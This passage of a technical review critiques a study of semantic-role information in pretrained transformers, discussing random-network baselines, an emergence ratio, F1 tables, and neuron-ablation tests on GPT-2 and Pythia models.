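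The study of semantic roles builds a random control into its main measure. Each question concerns one sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" for a sentence about a dog, and the network has to mark where the answer starts and ends. Griffiths and Musolesi score the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer, a measure known as F1. They compare a random network, a pretrained network with frozen layers and a fully fine-tuned one, and calculate

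$$\text{emergence} = \frac{F_{\text{frozen}} - F_{\text{random}}}{F_{\text{full}} - F_{\text{random}}}.$$

The result is 0 if pretrained layers are no better than random ones and 1 if they are as good as fine-tuned ones. For the largest network, it is 18.6 divided by 39.7, or 0.47.

The first three rows of the table give the main comparison. For the last two rows, the researchers froze all the token embeddings except that of the separator between the question and the sentence. Sizes exclude embeddings, and scores are percentages.

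| | 0.4M | 3.2M | 18.9M | 56.7M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Pretrained layers, embeddings trained on the task | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Random layers, embeddings frozen | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Pretrained layers, embeddings frozen | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |

In the main comparison, pretrained layers beat random ones by 12 to 19 points. With the embeddings frozen, the advantage shrank to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger networks, and the two smaller ones showed no significant difference. Most of the apparent benefit of pretraining therefore occurred only when the embeddings could adapt to the task.

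How to interpret this depends on which parts of the random baseline were trained, and the paper gives two conflicting descriptions. According to the methods section, the token embeddings and the output layer were trained, which would make the baseline close to Zhong and Andreas's random transformer. According to the results section, only the output layer was trained. The scores fit the second description better. In the three larger sizes, the random networks with frozen embeddings scored about two points higher than the main baseline, although they would have had far fewer trainable parameters if the first description is right. Overfitting could also explain this gap.

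If the baseline's embeddings did adapt, the main comparison is fair. Training the embeddings would then have added 13 points to the largest pretrained network and nothing to the random one, so the pretrained layers must have contained something the embeddings could use. If only the output layer adapted, the gap of 12 to 19 points combines the effects of pretraining and of training the embeddings.

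The stricter comparison avoids this confusion but may underestimate what the pretrained layers have learned. The separator token was never used in that role during pretraining, and its single vector is the only means of adapting the networks to the format of the questions.

Griffiths and Musolesi also trained probes on pretrained networks without adaptation and got scores of 10% to 26%. They take this to confirm that pretraining encodes semantic roles. They don't report results for the same probes on random networks, so part of the score could come from word identity and position, which random layers also preserve.

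### Causal tests on real inputs

Switching off part of a network and measuring the effect gives more direct evidence that the network uses that part. Griffiths and Musolesi looked for neurons whose activity distinguished agents (the people or things that carry out an action) from other roles. They trained a readout on frozen GPT-2 and Pythia models, set those neurons to zero and measured the change in accuracy on questions about agents. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen neurons.

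| Model | Agent neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-2, 355M | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia, 70M | −8.3 | −0.4 |
| Pythia, 160M | −1.5 | +0.2 |
| Pythia, 410M | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The changes are in percentage points, averaged over five runs. In the smallest model of each family, removing the agent neurons hurt performance substantially, while removing random ones had almost no effect. In the largest models, removing neurons selected in the same way made little or no difference. The researchers suggest that bigger models spread the information over more neurons. Whatever the reason, someone looking only at the pattern of activity would have given the same label to neurons the model needs and neurons it can do without.

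The random-neuron control shows that the choice of neurons matters, but not that training made those neurons useful. Some neurons in a randomly initialised network also matter more than others once a readout is trained on it. Running the same test on a randomly initialised GPT-2 with a trained readout would test whether training is responsible.

For recall, the equivalent test would be to switch off the two heads that show the induction pattern, in both a random transformer and a fully trained one, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from switching off other heads. If accuracy collapsed in both networks, both would contain a working induction circuit. The test would not show whether training built the fully trained network's circuit or refined an existing one, because accuracy would collapse in either case.
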